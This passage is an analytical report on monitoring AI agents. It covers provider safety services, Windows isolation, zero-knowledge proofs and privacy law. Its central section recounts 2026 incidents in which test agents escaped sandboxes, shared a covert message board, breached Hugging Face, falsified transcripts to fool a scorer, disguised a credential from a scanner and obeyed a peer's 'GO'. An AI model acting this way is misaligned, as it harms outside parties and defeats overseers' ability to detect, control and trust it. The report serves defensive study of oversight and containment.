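Enterprise Frontier Safeguards separates storing the records from searching them. The customer can keep the records in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of them for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberweapons or the use of stolen credentials. Alerts go straight to the customer, whose staff decide what to do, and nobody at Anthropic has to read the records or the alerts.

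OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, also looks for patterns across requests while the customer controls the storage or the keys. The customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI gets only the alert's category and severity. OpenAI can use these to decide whether to act against the account, and the customer can share more if it wants to appeal.

| Arrangement | Where prompts and responses are kept | Who reviews them |
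|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default | OpenAI's logs, usually for up to 30 days | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, zero retention | Only where the customer keeps them | Automated checks on each request |
| OpenAI, zero retention with Private Safety Processing | The customer's storage | Automated checks across requests; the customer investigates alerts |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | OpenAI keeps flagged content | Automated checks, and OpenAI's staff if needed |
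| Anthropic, Fable and Mythos models by default | Anthropic, for at least 30 days | Automated systems by default |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer's cloud account, if it chooses | Automated systems; the customer investigates alerts |

Both services would give the software company a longer record and a second reviewer, which is clearly better than discarding everything. But Anthropic's examples are mostly of serious misuse, and an agent that sends a customer list to the wrong repository may not resemble any of them. The software company would also have to trust a detector it didn't write, from a provider that may be reluctant to report its own model's misbehaviour.

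In their announcements, neither company promises customers the full reasoning or explains whether the automated systems read it. The provider could have these systems read the reasoning, since it has the text before encrypting it. It could then alert the operator when the reasoning conflicts with the task, without revealing the reasoning, but the operator would have no way to check the alert.

Model providers could also give full reasoning to customers who accept outside audits of how they use it. McCanna understood that an enterprise agreement could already provide access to the full text, although Anthropic's current guide describes only summaries and empty fields. Audits would partly address the worry about distillation, since a customer caught training a competing model would lose access. The text would still be sensitive, so the customer would have another store of secrets to protect,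 like its proxy's log.

Access after an incident would be easier to justify. The operator could send the provider the encrypted blocks from a single session and ask for the decrypted text, which would be far too little to train a rival model. This would work only if the operator had saved the blocks and the provider still had the key. Because the provider would be producing evidence about its own model, the operator might reasonably want an independent auditor to watch the decryption in a serious dispute.

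## Whether these defaults were the obstacle in the incidents of 2026

The software company's 3:10 a.m. transfer is a made-up example, but in 2026 agents did send data out of their sandboxes, and their operators often noticed late. The published accounts are detailed enough to check what the operators had recorded, who looked at those records and when anyone acted.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

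The best-documented case involves OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into software and retrieve a hidden string as proof. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet access, but they could install software from a package server that OpenAI hosted. They found ways to leave one another notes on that server. They also found ways to make it contact outside sites for them.

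Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents that were stuck began looking for ways to cheat.

METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, describes what happened next in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the main board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of those agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face. The agents' main motive seems to have been to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

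The technical report and a shorter account, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), show that people and monitoring tools had noticed parts of this much earlier:

| Date in 2026 | What came to notice | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | No recorded action to stop it |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged scanning of the internal network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
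| 5 July | After the agents' traffic crashed the package server, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI took the server offline, rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the breach | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
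| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual requests involving the package server's accounts | OpenAI began stopping the runs that day |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI told Hugging Face, and the public a day later |

Matthew Green is blunter in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026). He writes that a team saw an agent posting to the board in late May and did nothing, and that OpenAI acted only on 4 and 5 July, when the server crashed. He leaves out the alert of 27 June. Including it would make OpenAI look worse, because responders knew about the board by then and let the run continue. Yet OpenAI says the leaders of the July response did not realise that the board existed or what it meant. They rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the messages, and agents had a new board working by 8 July.

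Hugging Face locked the agents out six days before the alert that finally led OpenAI to stop them, although it did not yet know whose agents they were. Scientific American reports that Hugging Face publicly said its own AI had been integral to detecting and investigating the attack.

### What delayed OpenAI

None of these accounts says that encryption delayed detection. OpenAI's technical report doesn't describe certificate pinning or protected memory as an obstacle either.

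This is unsurprising, because OpenAI controlled most of the places where the data were readable. It ran the package server, where the agents' early notes were plain text files. As the provider, it also had the models' full reasoning, which it withholds from customers. According to its report, agents first wrote a file to an outside account at 20:04 UTC on 26 May. OpenAI could date this because the request went through its own web gateway and left a record.

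The report describes agents encrypting one stolen archive before posting it publicly, and using encrypted DNS while mapping Hugging Face's databases. Encrypting the archive was the agents' choice, not a default, and both events happened on 12 July, after the breach had begun. OpenAI doesn't link either to the delay.

Encryption could have made a difference even though these sources don't report that it did. METR could not have settled the question because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and response. OpenAI's list of remedies is better evidence that encryption made no difference, because the list doesn't include decrypting traffic. It includes tighter network limits, sensors on host machines, tripwires, more monitoring of the models' reasoning and a tool for stopping tests quickly. It also includes detecting data that leaves over approved connections, which might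 require reading some of that traffic.

Material that OpenAI had recorded but not read explains much more than these defaults do. METR later worked from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' often frank reasoning. One agent noted that attacking outside infrastructure was "outside intended scope" and continued anyway because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. But OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring of reasoning on internal coding work rather than research runs like these.

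OpenAI says its current reasoning monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That would have been about nine days before the alert of 19 July. The estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI studied the incident closely before making it, and the report doesn't include how many false alarms the monitor raises. OpenAI had also switched off its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. One of those safeguards, a second model that reviews risky commands, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested.

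The best-supported cause of the delay before the breach is that people saw warnings and did not act on them. By 27 June, responders had already connected the scanning with the message board, so better access to content would have helped little that day. OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

Even on 19 July, responders began stopping the runs only at 17:37 UTC, more than five hours after the alert at 12:03. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets and took full control of a machine underneath their container. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool. The technical report mentions no attempt to use these credentials against the tool, but an agent that did so might have hidden more from the operator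 than any encryption default would.

Fortune (2026) reported in August that new automated monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. Staff must then pause the run unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If this rule had applied to the alert of 19 July, the runs should have stopped by about 13:03, about 100 minutes before the agents read the secrets at 14:43.

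However, OpenAI's position was unusually favourable. A company that rents its model can't read the model's full reasoning, so it could not copy OpenAI's main remedy. It also doesn't run the code-hosting site where its agent might leave messages. Encryption could matter more for such a company than it did in these incidents.

### Records the agents falsified

Agents had falsified actions in at least 96 of METR's transcripts, about 7 per cent. For example, a transcript might show a harmless command with output that the command had not produced. All the examples METR found were small tests and easy to spot.

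The agents wanted to deceive the automated scorer. They had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed the scorer would check their transcripts for cheating, but OpenAI's version of the test did not. At least 20 per cent of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and some looser estimates were about half. METR found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to evade people. The clearest were at Hugging Face, where agents gave malicious files innocent-sounding descriptions.

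OpenAI's account is hard to reconcile with METR's. OpenAI reported that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its scorers and monitors see. METR says the falsified actions were in the transcripts OpenAI gave it, which it believed were the genuine record. OpenAI may have meant a different set of logs. The two organisations published on the same day, and METR had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand, so neither document addresses the discrepancy.

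Whoever is right, falsified records don't explain the late detection. METR first saw them in runs from 9 July, weeks after staff had noticed the message board. METR couldn't rule out subtler tampering, though, and some transcripts had gaps because the agents' containers had restarted.

The falsified actions strengthen the case for keeping a second record on another machine. A kernel-level monitor in the virtual machine around the sandbox might have caught the difference between what an agent ran and what its transcript showed, but on 9 July agents took control of that virtual machine.

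An operator also can't count on agents to report one another. METR searched the transcripts for agents that had considered telling a human what was going on. It found between three and six, and none did.

### How other incidents came to light

Earlier in the year, OpenAI had paused internal use of a model designed to work alone for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed the pause on 20 July, several weeks after the company had restored limited access. Staff had found problems while monitoring a small internal deployment. In one case, the model was instructed to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. It spent about an hour finding a way around its sandbox and then posted the results publicly on GitHub.

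In another case, the model disguised a login credential so that a security scanner would not recognise it. It explained this openly in its reasoning and in its comments to the user. The scanner could read everything the model wrote, so decryption would not have helped. OpenAI's existing controls checked one action at a time, and each step could look acceptable on its own. The company added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and those they missed were minor.

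Outside researchers found another message board on DseWiki, a German site for programmers. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages over six weeks, posted by agents using 3,700 self-chosen names. The Next Web reports more than 15,000 edits and dates the incident to May. No automated monitoring caught it. OpenAI officials learned of it some weeks before Reuters made it public on 4 September. Anyone could have read the messages, so the difficulty was knowing to look there.

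On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that agents in its research environment had sent training and evaluation data to outside services. *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than 50 images from ChatGPT users had appeared online. OpenAI was removing images from hosting sites and had notified dozens of third parties, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). OpenAI found these cases by reviewing past activity, so some record of them presumably existed before the review. The agents had also made unexpected contact with US government websites, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026). In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI still ranks the July breach as the most severe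 activity of this kind it has found.

The leaked images are probably the best argument from 2026 for reading an agent's traffic. A decrypting proxy could have checked the file before it left, whereas a review can find an upload only afterward. But an allowlist that left out public file-hosting sites should have stopped the upload without decryption, provided the agents couldn't get around the allowlist.

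Some failures had simpler causes. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta also said their models had hacked real systems during testing. Green describes incidents at Anthropic and Google in which an outside vendor's test environment turned out to have direct internet access. In its tests, the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models in the Hugging Face attack, had taken two unsanctioned actions on outside services. OpenAI notes that the agents had no explicit instructions about what they could and could not do with open internet access, and the institute thought this might have contributed.

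### Better containment or trust in another model

Green describes two camps. Many security specialists think the laboratories simply did a poor job. On this view, engineers know how to build sandboxes that work and how to monitor experiments, and the laboratories need security teams with the authority to overrule researchers. The other camp, which he associates with AI alignment, thinks a sufficiently intelligent agent will find a way out of any sandbox. It also holds that useful agents need a lot of information, so nobody can seal them off completely, and that the only lasting solution is to build agents that don't want to do harm.

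Green agrees with the security specialists that the laboratories have contained their agents badly, so badly that outsiders can't tell whether the models or the infrastructure are to blame. He also reports a later case in which OpenAI paused training of its newest internal model after catching an agent in contact with an outside chatbot. But he doubts that better sandboxes will be enough, and concludes that "a warden-guarded sandbox is just another version of the alignment problem". He reasons that if information has to flow in and out, it must be checked, and agents produce far more than people can read. Another model will therefore have to check it, and the operator will have to trust that model.

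METR's own investigation gives some support to this. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so METR had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading. The model missed some of the falsified actions and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it did not clearly report that an agent had behaved deceptively. METR saw no sign that the model was lying but couldn't rule it out. But METR couldn't have done the investigation in the time available without AI help.

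The alerts OpenAI received came from network scanning, a crashed server and unusual account activity, which suggests that monitoring doesn't always require understanding an agent's intentions. A sandbox without internet access, for example, shouldn't be contacting an outside website, whatever the agent's reason. For that kind of sandbox, the evidence favours the security specialists. The other camp's argument is stronger for a coding agent that routinely browses the web and uploads files, because a harmful upload can look like a permitted one.

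OpenAI's reasoning monitors also depend on a model's written reasoning, which Fortune notes isn't always an accurate guide to its motives. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki said the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions in that reasoning. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI researchers had warned that the company's new model, Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessor. An operator could miss what such a model was doing even after reading everything it wrote.

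Green worries most about agents that are too obedient. In the Hugging Face attack, one agent identified a proposed action as unauthorised and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and Green reports that the first reversed its decision. He expects someone will eventually exploit such obedience with a message that tells an agent to do something harmful and to pass the message on to other agents. The message could spread by email or through shared documents without any agent leaving its sandbox. To catch it, an operator would have to inspect what its agents receive as well as what they send, and much of what they receive comes from people.

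## Monitoring agents on systems that people also use

An operator that reads everything its agents send and receive will also read what people write to them, and if agents and people share a machine, it may read things that don't involve an agent. Reversing a security default is safe for those people only if the change affects only the agent. A company can meet this condition by adding its certificate authority to a container's trust store, which only the agent's programs use. Adding it to the trust store on an engineer's laptop doesn't meet the condition, because her browser will accept the authority too.

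Even then, the agent's own traffic may include people's data, so the operator still has to decide how long to keep it and who may read it.

### Machines, accounts and labels

The most thorough separation is to run the agent on a machine or in a container that no person uses. The operator can then decrypt all the traffic and log every file opened there without first sorting the agent's activity from anyone else's. Microsoft sells such machines as Windows 365 for Agents, which became generally available in June 2026. An agent takes a cloud PC from a pool, does its task and returns the PC, which the service then resets (Marcussen, 2026, *Windows 365 for Agents*). The reset deletes customer data but could also destroy evidence, so the operator should copy its records elsewhere before the task ends.

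If the agent has to share a machine, it can at least have its own account. Operating systems keep each account's files and programs separate, and they can log which account started a program. The agent also needs its own credentials for outside services. If it pushes code with the engineer's token, the code-hosting site records her as the source of the change, and the company can't revoke the agent's access without revoking hers. A separate trust store, such as the one that holds a single sandbox's certificate authority, lets the company decrypt the agent's traffic without also decrypting the engineer's.

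Identifiers let services tell agents from people. In November, Microsoft (2026) began extending Entra Agent ID, an identifier in its sign-in service, to agents built on other companies' platforms, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's, and expected to finish in December. An administrator can use the identifier to apply an access rule to an agent or revoke its access. But the identifier helps only if the agent signs in as itself. If the agent works in a browser where an engineer has already signed in, its requests reach the site as part of her session.

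People who use a monitored system also need to know about the monitoring. *Challenges in Network Management of Encrypted Traffic* (2018) argues that a network device should interfere with traffic only openly, and only if the security policies of both endpoints allow it. On a company or shared computer, someone other than the user may set the policy, but the user still has to know what it is. Decrypting proxies generally don't meet the paper's standard even when no employee is involved, because the operator of the website at the other end seldom knows they are there.

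### Agent accounts in Windows

Microsoft began testing separate accounts for agents in Windows 11 in late 2025. *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes an "agent workspace", a separate Windows session where the agent has its own desktop and can work while the person keeps using theirs. The feature is off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, and it is then on for everyone who uses the machine.

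An agent in the workspace can ask to read and change files in six of the user's folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. Later test versions ask the user for consent and let her choose a different setting for each agent. The access is still broad, because people keep payslips and medical letters in Documents. Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025) adds that agents must carry a signature from a trusted source, and that Windows can revoke the signature if an agent turns out to be harmful.

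Microsoft's principles for the feature partly suit an operator. An agent's actions should be distinguishable from the user's, and Windows should be able to check the agent's account of its activity against a tamper-evident log. But another principle is that administrators should have no special access to an agent, which answers only to the owner it acts for. This protects a home user from anyone else who administers the computer. On a work laptop, it is unclear who the owner is, and if it is the engineer, the principle would shield the agent from the company responsible for it.

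Microsoft takes a different approach in its products for companies. In May, Microsoft (2026) announced that security teams would be able to investigate local agents' file access and network behaviour in the same data they use for the rest of the machine. In June it previewed Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which let a developer declare what an agent may access and have Windows enforce the limits. The containers became generally available in October 2026. *Microsoft Execution Containers*, a post from that month, gives the reason that "an agent cannot be its own security authority."

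Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) sets out several degrees of separation. Three of them matter most here:

| Arrangement | Whose account the agent uses | What it shares with the employee | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process isolation | The employee's | Her Windows session, within set limits on files and network | Available; GitHub Copilot's command-line agent uses it |
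| Session isolation | Its own | The laptop, but not her desktop, clipboard or input devices | Previewed in June, at first without an interactive desktop |
| Cloud PC | Its own | Nothing on her laptop | Available since June |

Process isolation is the lightest option and probably the one most engineers will encounter, since it keeps a coding agent responsive. The agent runs in the employee's session, so the account name no longer shows which of them acted. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* says Windows can tag the agent's processes and access tokens instead. The October post said only that Windows would "soon" let Entra, the sign-in service, help distinguish agents' activity from users'. Operators should check what the tags cover on their own machines before relying on them.

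Companies can also set an upper limit on what contained agents may do. Microsoft's *A guide to governing local AI agents with Intune* (2026) explains how this works in Intune, its tool for managing company devices. An administrator marks each folder as forbidden, read-only or open to changes, and decides whether the agent gets network access. When the agent requests a container, Windows compares the request with the limit and refuses anything beyond it. The limits first covered process containers and two coding agents, GitHub Copilot CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI.

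The guide also describes a control that restricts the user along with the agent. A company can configure Intune to block a laptop from protected company resources if it detects a forbidden agent app there, even while the agent is idle. The engineer loses her own access until she removes the app. That may be a fair way to ban software, but it's a poor way to deal with an approved agent that has begun to misbehave. Microsoft's November announcements included controls that restrict a risky agent without affecting the employee's access.

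### An employee and an agent on one laptop

Suppose an engineer at the software company runs the coding agent on her work laptop under her own account. She also lets it use her browser, which is signed in to the code-hosting site, her work email and the company's chat service. At lunch she uses the same browser to check her bank balance and write to her doctor. The company wants the record of the agent's activity that it lacked after the 3:10 a.m. transfer, but it has no legitimate interest in her personal browsing.

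Some of the agent's network traffic is easy to separate from the engineer's. The company can put the agent's command-line tools in a container, send their requests through a decrypting proxy and make only that container trust the proxy. None of the engineer's traffic goes through the proxy.

The browser is much harder. Her requests and the agent's come from the same program, which trusts the same certificate authorities for both, and requests to the same site may even share a connection. A proxy that decrypts the browser's traffic will also decrypt the message to her doctor. The company could exempt banks and clinics, but it would have to list them in advance and would miss some. Exemptions also don't help with the code-hosting site or her email, because she works in both all day and the agent might leak something through either.

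A second browser profile would give the agent its own logins. But in Chrome, both profiles would still accept a certificate authority that the company had installed on the machine, so a separate profile doesn't solve the decryption problem. The company could instead rely on the runtime's log of the pages the agent asked the browser to open. This log captures none of the engineer's activity, but it may not show what a page sent after it opened.

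Memory monitoring can also separate the agent's activity from the engineer's. A kernel monitor can follow the agent's process and the programs it starts, and read their requests before they are encrypted. Those programs don't include a browser that was already open. The company should not monitor that browser's memory, because doing so could expose the engineer's passwords and the pages she had open.

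Files are the easiest of the four to monitor. The company can record each file that the agent's processes open, with the time and a hash of the contents, and ignore the files the engineer opens herself. But an agent running under her account can open almost any file she can, and a logged filename alone can reveal that she is seeing a lawyer. Limiting the agent to the project folder prevents this and shortens the log.

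The agent needs its own mailbox and chat account. If it sends email from the engineer's account, the mail server lists her as the sender, and the company would have to search her mailbox to find out what the agent wrote. With separate accounts, the company can log what the agent sends and what people address to it.

Approvals have a similar weakness. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) proves that a service cannot reliably distinguish a person's approval from an agent's if both can reach it only through a machine the agent controls. The service needs a trusted device outside the agent's control, such as a suitably designed app on the engineer's phone.

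| Kind of data | What the company can monitor on the laptop | What should move elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | Requests from the agent's container | The agent's web browsing |
| Memory | The agent's process and the programs it starts | Anything the agent does in the engineer's browser |
| Files | Files the agent's processes open in the project folder | Work that needs her personal folders |
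| Messages | Messages to and from the agent's own accounts | Anything the agent sends or reads as her |

The agent could run in a separate account on the user's laptop, if its browser there has its own trust store. A cloud PC is safer, because a monitor with administrator rights on the laptop could reach every account on it. Either way, somebody has to create the agent's accounts, pay for extra licences and decide what each account may do.

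Some jobs don't allow this separation. An assistant that sorts the engineer's email has to read her mailbox. The company could let it draft replies but not send them, and log only the drafts. The company would then know less about what the assistant had read, but that seems a reasonable tradeoff for not keeping a copy of her correspondence.

### Proving that traffic obeys a rule

A cryptographic method might let a company enforce rules on a shared laptop without reading anybody's traffic. *Zero-Knowledge Middleboxes* (Grubbs, Arun and colleagues, 2022) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. The program sending the traffic proves to a device on the network that the traffic obeys the network's rule. APNIC's *Unpacking zero-knowledge middleboxes* (2022) explains that network operators had resisted encrypted DNS because it stopped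 them from filtering domains and scanning for malware.

Take a rule that forbids looking up any name on a blocklist:

1. The network gives the program the rule.
2. The program opens an ordinary TLS 1.3 connection to its DNS resolver and sends an encrypted lookup. The network device keeps a copy of the encrypted data and of the messages that set up the connection.
3. The program produces a proof that it decrypted the data correctly, found the name inside and checked that the name isn't on the list.
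4. The device checks the proof. If the proof fails or never arrives, the device blocks the traffic.

The device knows the setup messages *h*, the encrypted data *c* and the rule *P*. The program proves that it knows a key *k* and a message *m* such that *k* is the key that *h* established, decrypting *c* with *k* gives *m*, and *P(m)* is true. The device learns neither *k* nor *m*. The proof must tie *k* to *h* because, with the encryption methods TLS uses, a dishonest program might otherwise find a different key that decrypts *c* to a harmless message.

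Grubbs (2022) lists three requirements for the design: it must not weaken the encryption, it must let networks enforce policies, and it must not require changes to servers. A decrypting proxy meets the last two but not the first, at least for the person whose traffic it reads.

Most of the computing burden falls on the sender. For DNS filtering over a long-lived connection, Grubbs and colleagues report that the device takes 2 to 5 milliseconds to check each proof, while the program takes several seconds to produce one. At 5 milliseconds each, one processor could check 200 proofs a second. If each proof took three seconds to produce, an agent that made 200 lookups in a task would need ten minutes to produce them all. The program may also have to store hundreds of megabytes of supporting data. In a talk in July 2022, Grubbs and colleagues called the method too slow for interactive web browsing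 but close enough to be a "tantalizing target for future optimization".

Zhang, DeStefano and colleagues, in *Zombie* (2024), call the earlier system's performance impractical. Their system does most of the work on each proof in the idle time between requests, which brings the added delay for a DNS lookup below 300 milliseconds. The device can also let traffic through and check the proof afterwards. This removes the delay, but a forbidden request may already have left before the check.

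The operator doesn't have to trust the agent's software, because a dishonest program can't produce a valid proof of a false statement. That property suits untrusted agents very well, but in most other respects the method suits them badly. The operator learns only that each request obeyed a rule written in advance. If the agent sent out the customer database in a form the rule didn't recognise, the security team would have a valid proof but no copy of the request. The work also grows with the amount of data, so a one-megabyte upload requires far more of it than a domain name.

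An operator that owns both the agent and the machine can and should inspect the agent's traffic directly. Zero-knowledge proofs make more sense where inspection would be wrong or impossible. The company could use them to filter lookups from the engineer's browser without learning which clinic she uses. A vendor that runs its agent in a sealed environment on the company's server could prove that every request went to an approved address without revealing the contents. Both uses are still hypothetical and would require the browser or agent vendor to add software to generate the proofs.

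### Interception and consent in the United States

The US Wiretap Act forbids intercepting the contents of a communication on its way from sender to recipient. It allows interception if one party consents, unless the interceptor intends to commit a crime or another legal wrong. Some states, including California, require every party's consent for many kinds of communication.

*Balancing Safety and Privacy* (De Mello Barreto, 2025), which is about AI providers that watch for misuse by their users, lists other exceptions in the wider statute, the Electronic Communications Privacy Act. They cover the ordinary course of business, protecting a provider's rights and property, and emergency disclosures. The paper also notes that companies usually rely on their privacy policies to establish consent, and that people often question whether this is legally enough.

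When the coding agent uploads a file from its own container, the software company has a good argument that it is the sender and can consent to its own monitoring. When a customer writes to the company's agent, the company can argue that it is the recipient. But the company is neither the sender nor the recipient of the engineer's message to her doctor. To monitor that message, it would need her consent or one of the other exceptions, and in a state like California it might need the doctor's consent too. The company therefore has a legal reason to keep the agent out of her browser.

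Courts haven't settled how the Act applies to agents, a problem the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) discusses in its comments to NIST on securing AI agents. The Act treats messages in transit differently from messages in storage, but an agent's traffic is continuously copied and stored as it moves. A command the agent sends to a tool might count as the content of a communication under one provision and as technical data under another. ICLE points to class actions that accuse AI transcription services of unlawful interception, and worries that similar rulings about agents could deter legitimate monitoring.

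The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 seems to help, because it protects monitoring "for cybersecurity purposes". But ICLE considers that protection fragile, because current guidance doesn't clearly define those purposes and Congress has repeatedly extended the law for short periods.

### European data protection and the workplace

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whenever the agent's records contain information about an identifiable person. Article 32 requires appropriate security measures, but Article 5 requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and keep it no longer than necessary.

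The usual legal basis for security monitoring is "legitimate interest". According to ICLE, European regulators accept network security as a standard example but expect a documented assessment first. The company has to identify the interest, show that the monitoring is necessary for it, and weigh it against the interests of the people affected. Monitoring an agent in its own container should pass fairly easily. Decrypting the engineer's browser traffic to watch the same agent may fail the necessity test, because the company could have moved the agent to a container instead.

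Consent helps less in Europe than in the United States because European regulators generally doubt that an employee can freely refuse her employer. Even if she consents, she is entitled to know about the monitoring. In *Bărbulescu v Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had failed to protect a man whose employer had read his private messages at work. The Romanian courts had not checked whether he had been warned about the nature and extent of the monitoring.

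National authorities also judge whether workplace monitoring is proportionate. France's regulator fined Amazon's French warehouse business €32 million over its monitoring of staff, though the country's highest administrative court later reduced the fine. ICLE concludes from the case that even an operational or security reason may not be enough to justify such monitoring.

The ePrivacy Directive also generally requires a company to get a user's consent before storing or reading information on her device, unless this is strictly necessary for a service she has asked for. ICLE says it's unresolved whether security monitoring of an agent would qualify for this exception. That is a much bigger problem for the engineer's laptop than for a server that nobody uses.

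### Logging under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their life, so that people can identify risks and follow how the systems are working. Providers and deployers (the Act's word for organisations that use a system) must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

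These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products such as medical devices.

A coding agent that replaces a payment module probably isn't high-risk, so these provisions wouldn't require the software company to log it. The Act's list of high-risk uses does include AI systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. A language model that reviews the agent's sessions wouldn't normally count as one, but the same model might if the company used it to review everything on the engineer's laptop, including how she worked.

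### The telemetry paradox

ICLE describes a "Telemetry Paradox" in which the detailed records that make an agent safer to run also increase the amount of personal data a company handles, and with it the risk of surveillance. The company can't easily tell beforehand which records are lawful, and ICLE argues that this legal uncertainty makes companies monitor their agents too little.

One of its examples is a hospital whose agent helps process insurance claims. To detect prompt injection and odd billing, the hospital needs logs of the agent's commands and reasoning. Those logs may contain health information that US law requires the hospital to keep to a minimum, and European law may also apply if any patients are European. Another example is a software firm whose agent works for many customers. The firm can detect an intruder moving between customers only by comparing sessions, but each customer's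 contract may set a different date for deleting the same log.

Companies can get into legal trouble over both how they monitor and what data they keep. In two cases ICLE cites, the US Federal Trade Commission faulted the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for using AI surveillance without reasonable safeguards, and required the alcohol delivery firm Drizly to delete data it no longer needed. ICLE reads the Rite Aid case as setting a minimum duty to monitor, which seems a stretch, since that case was about facial recognition of shoppers.

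The economic argument uses a model by Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb. Let *v* be the chance of a breach without extra security, *L* the loss it would cause, and *S(z)* the chance that remains after the company spends *z*. The company chooses *z* to maximise

(*v* − *S(z)*)*L* − *z*.

The company stops spending on monitoring when another dollar would prevent only a dollar of expected loss, or −*S′(z)L* = 1. If legal review and money set aside for lawsuits add *k* dollars to each dollar of monitoring, it stops at −*S′(z)L* = 1 + *k* instead. It then spends less on monitoring, because each additional dollar prevents less loss than the one before. ICLE adds that monitoring also looks less useful if the company hesitates to rely on the monitoring records after an incident.

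ICLE's argument that legal uncertainty discourages monitoring is persuasive, but it gives little evidence of how large the effect is. ICLE cites a result that worthwhile spending on security rarely exceeds 37 per cent of the expected loss to others, and concludes that modest uncertainty could eliminate much useful monitoring. That doesn't follow, because a ceiling on spending doesn't show how sharply companies cut back when the cost rises. ICLE also argues by analogy from a study in which the GDPR drove about a third of apps out of Google's app store, but it doesn't count the companies that stopped logging their agents because of legal doubt. Its view that smaller firms suffer most is plausible, since they have fewer lawyers.

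Keeping people's data more separate from the agent's would reduce the problem without any change in the law, because much of the uncertainty comes from mixing the two. The software company can avoid much of the mixing by giving the agent its own machine, but the hospital can't, because its agent works on patients' information.

### Limits on keeping and reading the records

ICLE accepts that rules against general interception protect people, as do rules that stop employers from using security logs for performance reviews. It objects to restrictions on records that reveal little, serve mainly to detect or investigate breaches, and already have limits on access, storage time and other uses. Its examples of low-risk records include error codes, basic data about tool calls and authentication tokens. If ICLE means the tokens themselves, they are a strange choice, because anyone who reads a working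 token in a log can use it.

It asks NIST to sort monitoring data by sensitivity and publish model rules for how long to keep each kind and who may see it. De Mello Barreto suggests similar limits on government-mandated monitoring of people who might misuse AI. Automated systems would look only for specified dangers. Companies would delete data after a fixed period unless a warrant required them to keep it, and the police could not use the data for unrelated offences. An independent board would check whether the monitoring was gradually expanding.

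Most of this would work inside a company too. The software company could keep each request's destination, size and hash for a year, but delete the full contents after 30 days unless an alert or investigation required them. It might require two people to approve before anyone opened the contents, and record who looked and why. Managers would not get access for the purpose of judging staff.

Another reason to limit monitoring is that the monitoring system can itself leak private information. ICLE cites research in which attackers extracted private information at significantly higher rates through components such as filters and output monitors than by attacking the model alone.

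Deleting contents early can make a leak harder to investigate. OpenAI traced its agents' leaks by reviewing past activity, but a company that deletes contents after 30 days may discover a leak in the third month and never learn what data left. The company can reasonably keep contents longer on a machine that only the agent uses and where it handles little personal data, but it should delete them sooner on the engineer's laptop.
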